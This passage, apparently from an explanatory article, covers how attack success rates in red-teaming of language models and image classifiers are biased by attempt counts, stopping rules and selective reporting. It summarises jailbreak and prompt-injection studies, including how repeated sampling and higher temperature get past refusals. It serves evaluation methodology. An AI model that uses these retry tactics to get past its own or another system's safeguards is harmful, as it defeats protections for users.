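# Selection and stopping-rule bias in reported attack success rates

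## What an attack success rate counts

Adversarial testing, usually called red teaming in artificial intelligence (AI), means searching for inputs that make a system fail, such as a question worded so that a chatbot gives out information it should withhold. Testers commonly report an attack success rate (ASR), which is roughly the share of the things tried that worked. Developers cite these rates as evidence that a new model is harder to break than the last one, and researchers use them to rank attacks and defences. The rate depends on the system under test, but also on how many tries the testers allowed, when they stopped, and which results they chose to publish, so two careful teams can test the same system and report very different figures.

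Success rates of this kind were already common in tests of image classifiers, programs that assign a label to a picture. Researchers changed a photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice and counted how many of the changed pictures got a wrong label. One check per picture was enough, because an ordinary classifier gives the same picture the same label every time. A language model draws each word, or piece of a word, at random from a set of probabilities, so it can refuse a prompt once and comply with it the next time. Red teaming of language models was at first mostly a way to collect examples of weak points; *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes its growing use as a source of numbers. Many test suites still ran only one check per attack, as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) pointed out in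 *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025.

### A test with ten goals

Suppose a bank wants to test the assistant that answers its customers' questions. The tester lists ten things the assistant must never do, such as revealing another customer's balance. Each is a *goal*. She sends a message aimed at one goal, and a *judge* (a person, a fixed rule or another model) decides whether the response counts as a success. One message and its judged response make one *attempt*. If the attempt fails, she can reword the message. Each wording is a *candidate*, which she may keep, discard or send again. Sending the same candidate twice makes two attempts, and the second may succeed where the first failed, because the assistant is a *stochastic target*, a system that can answer the same input differently each time. Her whole procedure for one goal is a *search*,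 which ends at the first success or when she has used up her *budget* of five attempts per goal.

Suppose an attacker has ten goals and makes up to five attempts at each, stopping after a success. The attacker achieves two goals on the first attempt, one on the second, one on the fourth and one on the fifth, and fails at the other five. The five achieved goals took 13 attempts and the five failed ones took 25, for a total of 38. The success rate is therefore 50% per goal (5 of 10) but 13% per attempt (5 of 38).

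In papers on language models, "attack success rate" usually means the per-goal figure, which is the bank's 50%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks meant to get past a model's refusals, gives a formula for the common version of the rate. Each goal scores 1 if any of the allowed responses passes the judge and 0 if none does, and the rate is the average over the goals. The paper notes that the result is a fraction of goals, not of individual responses. Chouldechova and colleagues call the name misleading because it suggests the share of attacks that worked. The complaint seems fair, since a reader who saw the bank's 50% under that name would probably conclude that half the messages got through, when about one in eight did.

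Scoring a search as 1 or 0 hides how many attempts a success took and how reliably the prompt works. A goal reached on the first attempt counts the same as one reached on the fifth. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes discounting successes that took more steps, but the discount is mild, since a success never scores below 0.8 with the paper's settings. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) observe in *The Great Pretender* that a prompt that works on 1 try in 10 can get the same score as one that works on all 10. They also stress that an automated judge may itself be random and give the same response different verdicts on different calls.

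Some studies divide successful attacks by all attempts, which gives quite different figures. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack 13 models by hiding instructions in material that the models read, such as emails and web pages. The success rate per attempt was 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the competition, and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least robust, a ratio of 17 to 1. But participants achieved 13 of 37 goals (35%) on Claude Opus 4.5 and all 37 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a ratio of less than 3 to 1. The 0.5% measures how often a single attempt succeeded, while the 35% is the share of goals that participants achieved with about 12,000 attempts at one model, or more than 300 per goal.

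The attack success rate here depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants saw the model's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging, so most tries were never judged. Excluding duplicates, the competition had 271,588 tries, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, which is a success rate of 3.2% per try or 12.8% per submission.

### What extra attempts do to the rate

Write p for the *per-attempt success probability*, the chance that one attempt on a given goal succeeds. Assume for the moment that p stays the same from one attempt to the next and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the outcome of another. One attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is what remains:

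P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Nguyen and colleagues consider an attack that succeeds on 1% of attempts (p = 0.01). The chance that 90 attempts all fail is 0.99^90, or about 0.40, so the chance of at least one success is about 60%. That chance is about 50% with 69 attempts and about 98% with 400, though the attack and the target are the same in each case. Ninety attempts at 1% do not add up to 90% because some runs contain two or more successes, and a goal can be broken only once.

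The same group also ran roughly this experiment. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model, without changing the wording or using any attack other than asking repeatedly. With one response per request, none of the 50 counted as a success. With 100 responses per request at the same settings, 25 of the 50 (50%) did, according to a grading model that followed written scoring instructions. An informal check by hand put the figure closer to 42%.

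Over a whole test set, the quantity of interest is *ASR@k*, the expected share of goals on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Using the average single-attempt rate as p in the formula gives the wrong ASR@k whenever goals differ in difficulty. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) instead gives each goal its own success probability and averages the outcomes over goals. For example, suppose half the goals have p = 0.02 and the other half have p = 0, so that the average is still 0.01. Ninety attempts per goal break about 84% of the first half and none of the second, or 42% overall, whereas the formula with p = 0.01 gives 60%. If attempts are independent, using the average rate always overestimates ASR@k when difficulty varies, because many of the extra attempts go to goals that have already been broken.

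Published figures show the gap. When CAISI repeated its attacks 25 times on five tasks an attacker might want an AI agent to carry out, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts in a test by the security firm Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives rates for 1 and 15 attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The fourth column below applies the formula to each single-attempt rate as if all goals were equally hard.

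| Source and target | One attempt | Attempts (k) | Formula with equal p | Reported for k attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | over 99.9% | 80% |
| The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Schneier on Security, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

The formula's estimate is too high in every case, and for Claude Opus 4.5 the error grows with k. The most likely reason is that some goals are easier to achieve than others, and CAISI found that attacks succeeded far more often on some of its five tasks than on others. Attempts that tend to fail together could also produce this pattern. The formula can be too low when a search learns from its failures, because later attempts may then be better than early ones. It is best used to see how strongly k affects the success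 rate, and only cautiously as a forecast.

### Stopping and selection

Two separate decisions can distort a rate, and people often run them together under the heading of trying until something works.

A stopping rule determines how many attempts are recorded for each goal. The bank's test used *first-success stopping* (ending the search on a goal as soon as one attempt succeeds), so the log has one attempt for each of the easiest goals and five for each unbroken goal. A per-attempt rate calculated from this log can be too high or too low, depending on how the tester averages. Stopping early doesn't change the share of goals broken within five attempts, because a goal counts as broken after one success whether or not she keeps attacking it.

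If a tester tries twenty attacks and publishes only the one with the highest score, that score will tend to overstate the attack's true success rate, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Selective reporting can also lower the published rate, as when a vendor shows only the attacks that its new filter was built to block.

The direction of the error in a published rate depends on what the tester did and on what the reader takes the rate to mean, so it is a mistake to assume that the rate must be inflated or to lower it as a precaution. Selective publication and early stopping need separate remedies because either can occur without the other. A team can stop every search at a fixed number of attempts and still publish only its best attack, and a team that publishes everything may have stopped each search at the first success.

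### Showing that a failure exists and measuring how often it occurs

How much this matters depends on what the test is for. Some adversarial testing aims only to find out whether a system can fail in a certain way. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this as a type of "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism of success rates because it produces examples rather than measurements. One verified success is enough for that purpose, even if the tester needed 10,000 attempts, stopped as soon as one worked and discarded the rest. CAISI's account of the competition, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, leads with a finding of this kind: in more than 250,000 attempts, participants found at least one successful attack against every model.

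The word "verified" matters because a judge's mistake can look like a success. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) quantifies this. If a procedure has probability ε of reporting a failure that is not real, then a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the system can fail in this way by 1/ε. With ε = 0.05 the factor is 20, enough to turn odds of 1 to 4 into odds of 5 to 1. This factor is a ceiling, since it assumes that the procedure would certainly have found a real failure. A test that finds nothing barely changes those odds when failures are rare, because a system that rarely fails will usually pass too.

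An attack that succeeds once against a stochastic target may fail when repeated. Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of the winning attacks against the same models they had originally succeeded against, and many did not work reliably the second time. If the judge was right about the original success, a failed rerun does not cancel it. The failure shows that the attack does not succeed on every attempt, so p is below 1.

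A single success shows that a system can fail, but it gives little information about how often attacks succeed or how soon a persistent attacker would break the system. Suppose a tester makes exactly 100 independent attempts on one goal, all with the same success probability p, and one succeeds. The standard exact 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. Across that range, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts runs from about 2% to more than 99%.

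Measuring an attack success rate therefore requires a plan that existence testing does not: a stated set of goals, a stated number of attempts, a record of failures as well as successes, and a judge whose errors have been checked. Even with such a plan, Kaur argues that a measured rate of harm is a joint property of the model, the procedure used to elicit the harm, the scoring rule, the threat model (the assumptions about what an attacker can do) and the tester's sampling method. Changing any of the last four changes the rate, even if the model stays the same.

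## Choose the quantity to estimate and keep it the same in comparisons

Statisticians call the quantity that a measurement is meant to estimate its *estimand*. In an election poll, the estimand is the share of all voters who favour a candidate, and the share among the thousand people who answered is an estimate of it. Papers that report an attack success rate often leave its estimand unclear. The term can refer to at least four different quantities, which can have very different values for the same system.

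### Four quantities with one name

| Quantity | Question it answers | Attacker it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success of one attempt | How often does a single attempt work, averaged over goals? | Someone with one chance, such as the sender of an email that an AI agent will read once |
| ASR@k | On what share of goals does at least one of k attempts work? | Someone who can try k times on each goal and can recognise a success |
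| Success of one fixed attack on new goals | How well does a ready-made attack work on goals that played no part in making or choosing it? | Someone who copies a prompt from a forum and inserts their own request |
| Share of goals broken by any attack in a set | On what share of goals does at least one of the attacks work? | Someone who knows every attack in the set and tries them all on each goal |

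Suppose the bank's tester has two ready-made wordings, A and B. Wording A succeeds half the time on four of her ten goals and never on the other six. Wording B succeeds half the time on four different goals and never on the rest. The mean success rate of one attempt is 20% with either wording. Five attempts per goal with A give an ASR@5 of about 39%, because each of the four vulnerable goals has a 97% chance (1 − 0.5^5) of at least one success. One attempt per goal with each wording succeeds on 40% of the goals on average, because eight goals now have an even chance of success. If the tester writes twenty new goals and A works half the time on only four of them, A's mean success rate per attempt on the new goals is 10%. The same assistant can therefore have a correctly calculated "success rate" of 10%, 20%, 39% or 40%, depending on which quantity the tester estimates.

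The calculation for a set of attacks extends the formula for repeated attempts. Write p_ij for the chance that one attempt with attack j succeeds on goal i. If each of m attacks gets one independent attempt, then

P(at least one attack breaks goal i) = 1 − (1 − p_i1)(1 − p_i2)…(1 − p_im)

and the share of goals broken by any attack is the average of this probability over goals. This quantity can only grow as the set gets larger, as ASR@k can only grow with k, so neither figure means much without the number of attacks or attempts beside it.

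Labels in published papers don't reliably show which quantity was computed. In an appendix on terminology, Chouldechova and colleagues point to two well-known jailbreaking studies that both report a "Top-1" rate. One lets the successful attack differ from goal to goal, while the other calculates each attack's rate over all goals and reports the highest. For the bank's two wordings, the first, more permissive definition gives an expected rate of 40%, although neither wording has a true rate above 20%.

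### When keeping the worst result is correct

An ordinary image classifier is *deterministic*, meaning it gives the same picture the same label every time. A tester can therefore run ten attacks on each picture and count the picture as broken if any of them works. She only has to check that the alteration stays within the permitted size and that the label is wrong.

Researchers in this field usually report *robust accuracy*, the share of pictures that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. Suppose two attacks each cause the classifier to mislabel 30 of 100 pictures, with 10 pictures in common. Together they cause errors on 50 pictures, so robust accuracy on this set is at most 50%. Reporting either attack alone would put the limit at 70%, which the tester already knows is too high. The pooled figure is an upper bound because an untried attack might succeed on some of the remaining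 50 pictures, while further testing can't undo the errors already found.

This reasoning shaped how image-classifier researchers report results. In their 2019 guidelines, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recommended taking the worst case separately for each picture, instead of averaging each attack over all pictures and quoting the strongest. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, which became a standard tool for doing this. It runs four attacks and counts a picture as robust only if the classifier classifies it correctly under all four.

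An upper bound on robustness may still be far above the true value. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) warns that running AutoAttack off the shelf is not enough to evaluate a defence. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how much a standard attack can miss. They limited the search to small slices of the space of possible alterations, where they could also check a grid of points by brute force. Against a deterministic defence called k-Winners-Take-All, a standard attack with one starting point found 63% of the pictures that any method could break. With twenty starting points it found 91%, and the brute-force search found 95%. On an undefended classifier, the same attack found 92% with one starting point and all of them with ten. The defence had made failures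 harder to find without removing them, so a tester who used only the single-start attack would have overestimated its robustness.

### Why a stochastic target is different

When the target is stochastic, one failure does not determine the result of the next attempt. If a tester keeps only the worst of many results, her measurement depends on the number of attempts as well as how often the target fails on the input. "Broken at least once" is still a true statement about the test, but the rate it gives is an estimate of ASR@k and can't be interpreted unless the tester states k, the number of attempts.

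Lucas and colleagues studied this problem in defences that add random noise to a picture before classifying it. If such a classifier labels a given picture correctly with probability c on one try, and the noise is fresh each time, it is right on all of N tries with probability c^N, which is about 35% for c = 0.9 and N = 10. If the defender instead draws the noise once and reuses it for every query, the classifier has the same average accuracy on the first try, but repeating the query does not help the attacker because the answer never changes. Lucas and colleagues call the randomised version's weakness to repeated queries the Nag Factor. They write as though the frozen classifier were at least as likely to be right on all N tries for each picture, but this holds only on average. A picture that the frozen noise happens to get wrong is wrong on every try, while the randomised classifier might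 still label it correctly.

Their first experiment used randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test picture, grouped the results into votes of different sizes and calculated how often votes of each size were wrong. Against an attacker who simply resubmits the same picture, the randomised version was less robust than the frozen version at every vote size, including the 100 copies per vote that the defence's designers had used.

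Randomness might still be useful if it made attacks harder to construct. To test this, the group ran a gradient-based attack, which uses the classifier's internals to decide how to alter a picture, against frozen and randomised versions of three defences. For randomised smoothing, the two versions were equally robust from about five copies per vote, and for a defence built on an energy-based model they were nearly identical. The exception was DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then cleans it up with a diffusion model, the kind used in many image generators. DiffPure kept 88% robust accuracy with fresh noise but only 67% with one frozen noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and using three eliminated the difference. The paper concludes that making these defences deterministic does not reduce their robustness, which is hard to reconcile with DiffPure's loss of 21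 percentage points under one frozen pattern. Freezing the noise in randomised smoothing also voids the method's mathematical guarantee.

Randomness can also cause testers to miss weaknesses. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), an attack with full access to the system reduced most of the deterministic defences it faced to nearly 0% robustness. Against randomised defences, it gave only loose upper bounds on robustness, apparently because random responses make it harder to find a good attack. A weak search can therefore make a stochastic system look more robust than it is. Counting any failure in a long run of attempts can make the system look too fragile, but this error does not reliably cancel the first.

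Language models are normally stochastic by design, but turning the randomness off may not make them deterministic. When Chouldechova and colleagues set a model to always choose the most likely next word, it sometimes gave different answers to the same request. They suspect this happened because of how their software split the model across several processors. A tester who wants to pool attacks as in image-classifier work should first check that rerunning some inputs gives the same outcomes.

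### What later tests of DiffPure measured

The published robust accuracy of DiffPure, a common test case for randomised defences, depends heavily on how the tester treats the noise. Most early evaluations built an attack and then tested the final picture once, after one random cleaning (purification). Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) objected in *DiffHammer* that a single test underestimates the risk from attackers who resubmit. They counted a picture as broken if any of several purifications led to a wrong label.

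*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) shows how much the rule matters by applying two rules to one attack on DiffPure. Robust accuracy was 17.19% if an error on any of ten purifications counted as a break, and 39.45% if the attack had to fool a majority of the ten. The two figures also describe different systems, since a defender obtains the second only by purifying each picture ten times and taking a vote. The 17.19% reflects far more than ten chances, because the any-of-ten check took place at every step of an attack that could run for 100 steps. It should not be read as the robust accuracy against someone who submits one finished picture ten times.

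Kassis and colleagues call the single-purification test statistically invalid, which seems too strong. One random purification gives little information about an individual picture, but the average over their 256 test pictures would estimate the mean success rate of one attempt without bias, provided each purification is fresh and the attack did not select it. The standard error would be at most about 3 percentage points. This mean is the right quantity for an attacker with one chance but not for one who can resubmit, so their objection is better understood as a claim about which attackers matter. They note that a login page may block someone after ten failures, while a spammer can usually keep trying.

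Du, Hill and Cai (2026) chose yet another quantity in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. They defined the defended classifier as its average over all possible purifications and approximated that average with 50. They warn that counting the first random failure during an attack can overstate how well the attack works. When they retested examples from DiffAttack, an earlier attack on DiffPure, robust accuracy was 55.49% with one fresh purification and 61.57% with 50. The DiffAttack paper had reported 46.88%, but it may have used different images, so the change of rule may not explain the whole gap.

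Averaging over more purifications can make a defence look worse. Against the stronger attack that Du and colleagues built, robust accuracy fell from 45.69% with one purification to 42.75% with 50. Averaging pushes each picture towards its more common result, so a picture that the classifier gets wrong 60% of the time becomes wrong almost every time, and one that it gets wrong 40% of the time becomes right almost every time. Averaging is useful because it makes results more stable. In three trials on the same 60 pictures, robust accuracy ranged from 48% to 58% with one purification and from 55% to 58% with 50.

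### Two conditions for a fair comparison

The most systematic treatment of these problems for language models is a paper by Chouldechova and colleagues in the NeurIPS 2025 position paper track. They mainly argue that comparing two success rates means comparing two estimands, the underlying quantities that the rates estimate. They use a medical trial as an analogy. Suppose 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. If the 65% is survival after two years and the 40% is survival after three, the comparison doesn't show which treatment is better, and a larger trial would only give more precise estimates of two quantities that shouldn't be compared.

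Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The estimands must be worth comparing (*conceptual coherence*), and each rate must measure its estimand (*measurement validity*). To state an estimand, a tester needs to specify what counts as success, the population of goals that the test goals represent, the conditions of the attack (such as the attacker's knowledge and resources), and how individual results combine into a success or failure for each goal. A precise definition is not enough. If a harmful response were defined as one that contains the word "hibiscus", to use the paper's example, anyone could measure it accurately but would learn nothing about safety.

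A comparison can satisfy one condition and fail the other. For example, two rates that both come from single attempts at the same goals can still be misleading if the judge makes more mistakes on one system than on the other. The goals can also be invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a public set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, written by Junjie Chu and colleagues for a large comparison of jailbreaks. One request asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten requests about political activities were meant to violate OpenAI's usage policy. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying with one of them would clearly violate the policy, that seven were borderline, and that two were clearly harmless. Answering the harmless requests raises the attack success rate even though the model has done nothing wrong.

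The choice of goals also makes it hard to interpret the common charts that compare one model's attack success rates across several kinds of harm. A rate of 60% for adult content and 20% for hate speech may mean that the model is weaker on adult content, or that the requests in that category were easier. The comparison would make sense if both sets of requests were sampled from what users actually ask, because the rates would then measure how often the model fails in real use.

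### Three case studies

Chouldechova and colleagues apply the framework to published results in three case studies. The earliest result is Yangsibo Huang and colleagues' comparison of attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. Their attack, Generation Exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks each word. Its success rate was 0.89, against 0.31 for GCG, an established attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the request. Huang and colleagues concluded that their attack was more effective.

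The two attacks had very different numbers of attempts. For Generation Exploitation, Huang and colleagues collected 8 responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 responses per goal. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge decided whether it succeeded. For GCG, they optimised the added string for 500 steps and then judged a single response. Generation Exploitation's 0.89 is therefore close to an ASR@392, while GCG's 0.31 is the success rate of a single attempt. Using the judge instead of the scoring model to pick the response would have raised the 0.89 only modestly, according to tests by Chouldechova and colleagues.

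If the settings made no difference and the responses were independent, a rate of 0.89 over 392 responses could come from a mean success rate per response anywhere from about 0.6% (if all goals were equally hard) to 89% (if each goal always succeeded or always failed). GCG's 31% lies inside that range, so the published figures do not show which attack does better with one attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest also giving GCG credit for any success among 392 of its 500 intermediate strings, but they did not run that comparison.

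Huang and colleagues had reported that models were more vulnerable under some settings than others. Chouldechova and colleagues tested in their second case study whether the settings mattered at all. They took the same 100 harmful requests and 49 settings and collected 49 responses to each request under each setting, about 240,000 per model. This let them separate the effect of changing the setting from the effect of trying again. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the success rate of a single response stayed near 0.2 under almost every setting, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings became more random.

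These two results are compatible because the average success probability can stay the same while the probabilities for individual goals change. For example, if two of ten goals always succeed and eight never do, the mean success rate of one attempt is 20%, and so is ASR@49. Under a more random setting, the two easy goals might succeed 92% of the time and the eight hard ones 2% of the time. The mean is still 20%, but each hard goal now has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 attempts, so ASR@49 rises to about 70%. The measured probabilities changed in roughly this way. Many goals became less likely to succeed on one attempt, while others rose from practically zero to slightly above it.

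The one-response success rate stays near 0.2 except at the highest *temperatures*, where the model picks unlikely words more often. Chouldechova and colleagues tested temperatures up to 2.0, beyond the original maximum of 1.0. On the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, one-response success rose more clearly with temperature, so some of that model's vulnerability came from the settings themselves. The experiment shows that repeated attempts can produce most of an apparent effect, but it doesn't establish how large the remaining effect is on other models.

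The third case study tests whether elaborate attacks beat plain repetition. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models, giving each jailbreak about 50 attempts per request. For their baseline, they sent each request unmodified and judged one response, which succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified requests to that model 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, and got at least one success for 83% of them. The best jailbreak in the original study scored 88%, give or take 4 percentage points, and most of the others scored below 60%. The best jailbreak therefore seems to add 57 percentage points over the one-response baseline, but it would add about 5 over plain repetition.

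That last subtraction is only suggestive, because the new experiment used a different judge from the original. Chouldechova and colleagues expect the two judges to agree on most responses, but a modest difference in strictness could erase a 5-point gap or double it. The 0.83 also comes from one fairly old model at an unusually high temperature, a setting that people using a chatbot's website typically cannot change. Because some of the 160 requests are harmless, neither figure measures how often the model gives dangerous answers.

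Even so, the repeated-request baseline is easy to run and hard to dispute. Nguyen and colleagues saw the same effect of repetition with a different set of requests. If a new attack gets 50 attempts per goal, the fair baseline is the unmodified request sent 50 times to the same model, with the same settings and judge. Only the difference between the two success rates is evidence that the attack's wording adds anything. Chouldechova and colleagues also suggest a tougher baseline, Best-of-N jailbreaking, which makes a small random change to the request before each attempt.

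### Real attackers do retry

Real attackers do not give up after one refusal, which is a good reason to report ASR@k. If a system lets people easily try hundreds of times, the success rate of one attempt would be falsely reassuring. But a comparison has to give both attacks the same number of attempts. An attacker who uses GCG can collect 392 responses just as one who uses Generation Exploitation can, so attackers' persistence does not justify comparing one attack's ASR@392 with the success rate of another attack's first attempt.

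The reply also requires the tester to choose k, the number of attempts. Ten may be right for a service that locks accounts but far too low for a spam filter. A very large k isn't a safe default either, because an attacker will eventually achieve any goal with a success probability above zero. The rate then no longer distinguishes a system that fails on half of attempts from one that fails on 1 in 1,000. For an attacker who must act once without being noticed, the mean success rate of a single attempt remains the better measure.

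ASR@k also assumes that the attacker can recognise a success. This is easy when the aim is to make an agent send an email, but much harder when the aim is to obtain technical instructions that the attacker could not have written. An attacker who cannot tell which of 392 answers is correct doesn't get the full benefit of having them. Generation Exploitation was more realistic than most studies in this respect because it used a scoring model to choose one response for the judge to evaluate.

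Equal numbers of attempts may not mean equal effort. GCG needs 500 optimisation steps to produce its final prompt, while resending an unmodified request needs no preparation. A tester could give both attacks the same number of responses from the target or the same amount of computation, and the two choices may favour different attacks. Either is defensible if it matches the attacker she has in mind and she applies it to every attack in the comparison.

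## Measure a search that stops at its first success

Many automated searches stop working on a goal as soon as they achieve it, so two attacks with the same budget can make very different numbers of attempts. Whether this matters depends on which success rate the tester calculates from the log.

As in the bank's test, early stopping does not change the share of goals broken within a common cap of K attempts, but only if the same judge ends the search and decides the reported result. If a fast scorer ends the search and a stricter judge reviews the result later, the attacker loses the remaining attempts on a goal whenever the scorer raises a false alarm. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of a real success and a 2% chance of a harmless response that the scorer flags by mistake. Over 100 attempts, 87% of goals would have at least one real success. But half of first flags are false, so a search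 that stops at the first flag ends with a real success on only 49% of goals.

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used this arrangement to test three Anthropic models. One attack, PAIR, has an attacker model rewrite its prompt after each refusal. It ran for up to 12 rounds in eight parallel streams and stopped early when a scorer reported a success. A panel of five other models then reviewed the flagged responses and upheld only 15.5% of those from Opus 4.8. The published rate for PAIR on that model is 7.66% (333 of 4,346 searches), which may be lower than the share of goals on which PAIR would have succeeded if it had continued after each false alarm.

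### Why 1/N overestimates the success probability

If a search stops at its first success, on attempt N, then 1/N is on average too high an estimate of the per-attempt success probability p. For example, a search that succeeds on its fourth attempt gives an estimate of one in four.

Assume again that attempts on a goal are independent and that p stays constant. For the first success to come on attempt n, the search must fail n − 1 times and then succeed, which has probability p(1 − p)^(n−1). Statisticians call this the geometric distribution. Averaging 1/N over it gives

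mean of 1/N = p + p(1 − p)/2 + p(1 − p)²/3 + … = −p ln(p)/(1 − p)

where the last step uses the standard series x + x²/2 + x³/3 + … = −ln(1 − x) with x = 1 − p. The sum begins with p, which is the contribution of searches that succeed on their first attempt. Every later success adds something more, so the mean is above p whenever p is between 0 and 1.

A true p of 0.1 gives a mean of about 0.26, and a true p of 0.01 gives about 0.047. The mean is too high by a factor of 1.4 at p = 0.5, 2.6 at p = 0.1 and 4.7 at p = 0.01, so the relative error is largest for the systems that are hardest to break. The error also makes systems look more alike, since a tenfold difference between 0.1 and 0.01 shrinks to about 5.5-fold. Testing more goals does not average out the bias, because it has the same direction on every goal.

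### A worked example with easy and hard goals

Suppose a test has 100 goals. Each attempt succeeds with p = 0.5 on half of them and with p = 0.01 on the other half. The search stops at its first success on each goal and gives up after 100 attempts. The true mean success rate of one attempt, averaged over goals, is 25.5%. The log would contain, on average:

| | Goals | Goals broken | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
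| Easy (p = 0.5) | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Hard (p = 0.01) | 50 | 31.7 | 3,170 |
| All | 100 | 81.7 | 3,270 |

The share of goals broken is 82%, which is the correct ASR@100. The true mean success rate of one attempt is 25.5%, but a tester could publish three other figures for it from the same log. The average of 1/N is about 37% if unbroken goals count as zero, and 45% if the tester leaves them out. Dividing total successes by total attempts gives 2.5%.

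The pooled rate of 2.5% is too low because the hard goals supply 97% of the attempts. The search makes about two attempts on an easy goal and about 63 on a hard one. For a goal with success probability p and a limit of K attempts, the expected number of attempts is (1 − (1 − p)^K)/p. The pooled rate is an average that weights each goal's success probability by this number, so harder goals count more.

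Pooling works if every goal has the same p. The expected number of successes per goal is 1 − (1 − p)^K, and dividing it by the expected number of attempts per goal gives exactly p. The pooled rate is then *consistent*, meaning that it converges to p as the number of goals grows. Pooling would also work for many independent searches on a single goal, as long as they all send the same prompt. In a test set that covers several kinds of harm, p is unlikely to be the same for every goal.

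The pooled rate also depends heavily on the cap. The next table repeats the example with different caps but the same target and search.

| Cap (K) | Share of goals broken | Average of 1/N, unbroken goals as zero | Total successes ÷ total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 10 | 55% | 36% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 82% | 37% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 37% | 2.0% |

A larger cap raises the share of goals broken and lowers the pooled rate. A developer could therefore get a reassuringly low "success rate per attempt" by letting the attack run longer. Pooling can also reverse a comparison between systems. Suppose a second system has p = 0.03 on every goal. Its pooled rate is 3%, slightly above the first system's 2.5%, although a single attempt is more than eight times as likely to succeed on the first system.

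The totals are still useful for measuring cost. In the example, this search needs about 40 attempts for each goal it breaks, and an attacker who pays for each message may want to know that. The figure is correct when it is reported as attempts per broken goal, along with the cap. It misleads when a reader takes its inverse as the chance that one attempt succeeds.

Before correcting a published rate, a reader should check what its denominator counts. Franco defines the success rate as confirmed jailbreaks divided by total attempts. For an attack that searches a tree of prompts, the denominator is 7,826, which is also the number of goals, so each "attempt" is an entire search. For a set of six fixed text transformations, the denominator is 46,956, or six inputs per goal. Against Opus 4.8, the reported rates are 8.52% of goals for the tree search and 0.17% of inputs for the transformations.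 These rates suggest that the tree search did fifty times better. But the 80 successful transformed inputs broke at most about 1% of the goals, so the tree search broke at least eight times as many goals.

### Ways to correct a per-attempt rate

The simplest correction is to count only the first attempt on each goal. In the example, 25.5 of the 100 first attempts succeed on average, which matches the true mean. This estimate is *unbiased* (right on average over many repetitions of the test) because no search can stop before its first attempt. It loses precision, though, because the tester ignores 3,170 of her 3,270 attempts. The standard error (the typical size of the random error) is about 3.6 percentage points.

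Lengyel proves in *Note on the Unbiased Estimation of a Function of the Parameter* that the only unbiased estimate of p from a single first-success count N is 1 if N = 1 and 0 otherwise, which is the result of the first attempt. For one goal, this estimate is nearly useless because it can only be 0% or 100%. It becomes informative when the tester averages it over many goals.

She can estimate the per-attempt rate more precisely by making ten attempts on every goal, even after one succeeds, and then continuing only on the unbroken goals. She calculates the per-attempt rate from the first ten attempts on each goal and the share of goals broken from the whole log. The standard error of the per-attempt rate falls from 3.6 to 1.1 percentage points. The average number of attempts per goal rises only from 33 to 37, because nearly all the extra attempts go to easy goals that would otherwise have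 taken about two.

The ten attempts must cover every goal. If the tester goes back only to the goals that she broke and makes a new set of attempts on each, the average success rate will be about 31%. The new attempts are unbiased for those goals, but the hard goals that survived are missing. (Retesting the attack that succeeded is a different matter, since it measures a selected prompt.)

#### Stopping at a later success

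Another solution is to change the stopping rule. Haldane (1945), in *On a method of estimating frequencies*, considered an observer who continues until a fixed number of successes, here called r. If the r-th success comes on attempt N, the natural estimate r/N is too high. Haldane proved that

(r − 1)/(N − 1)

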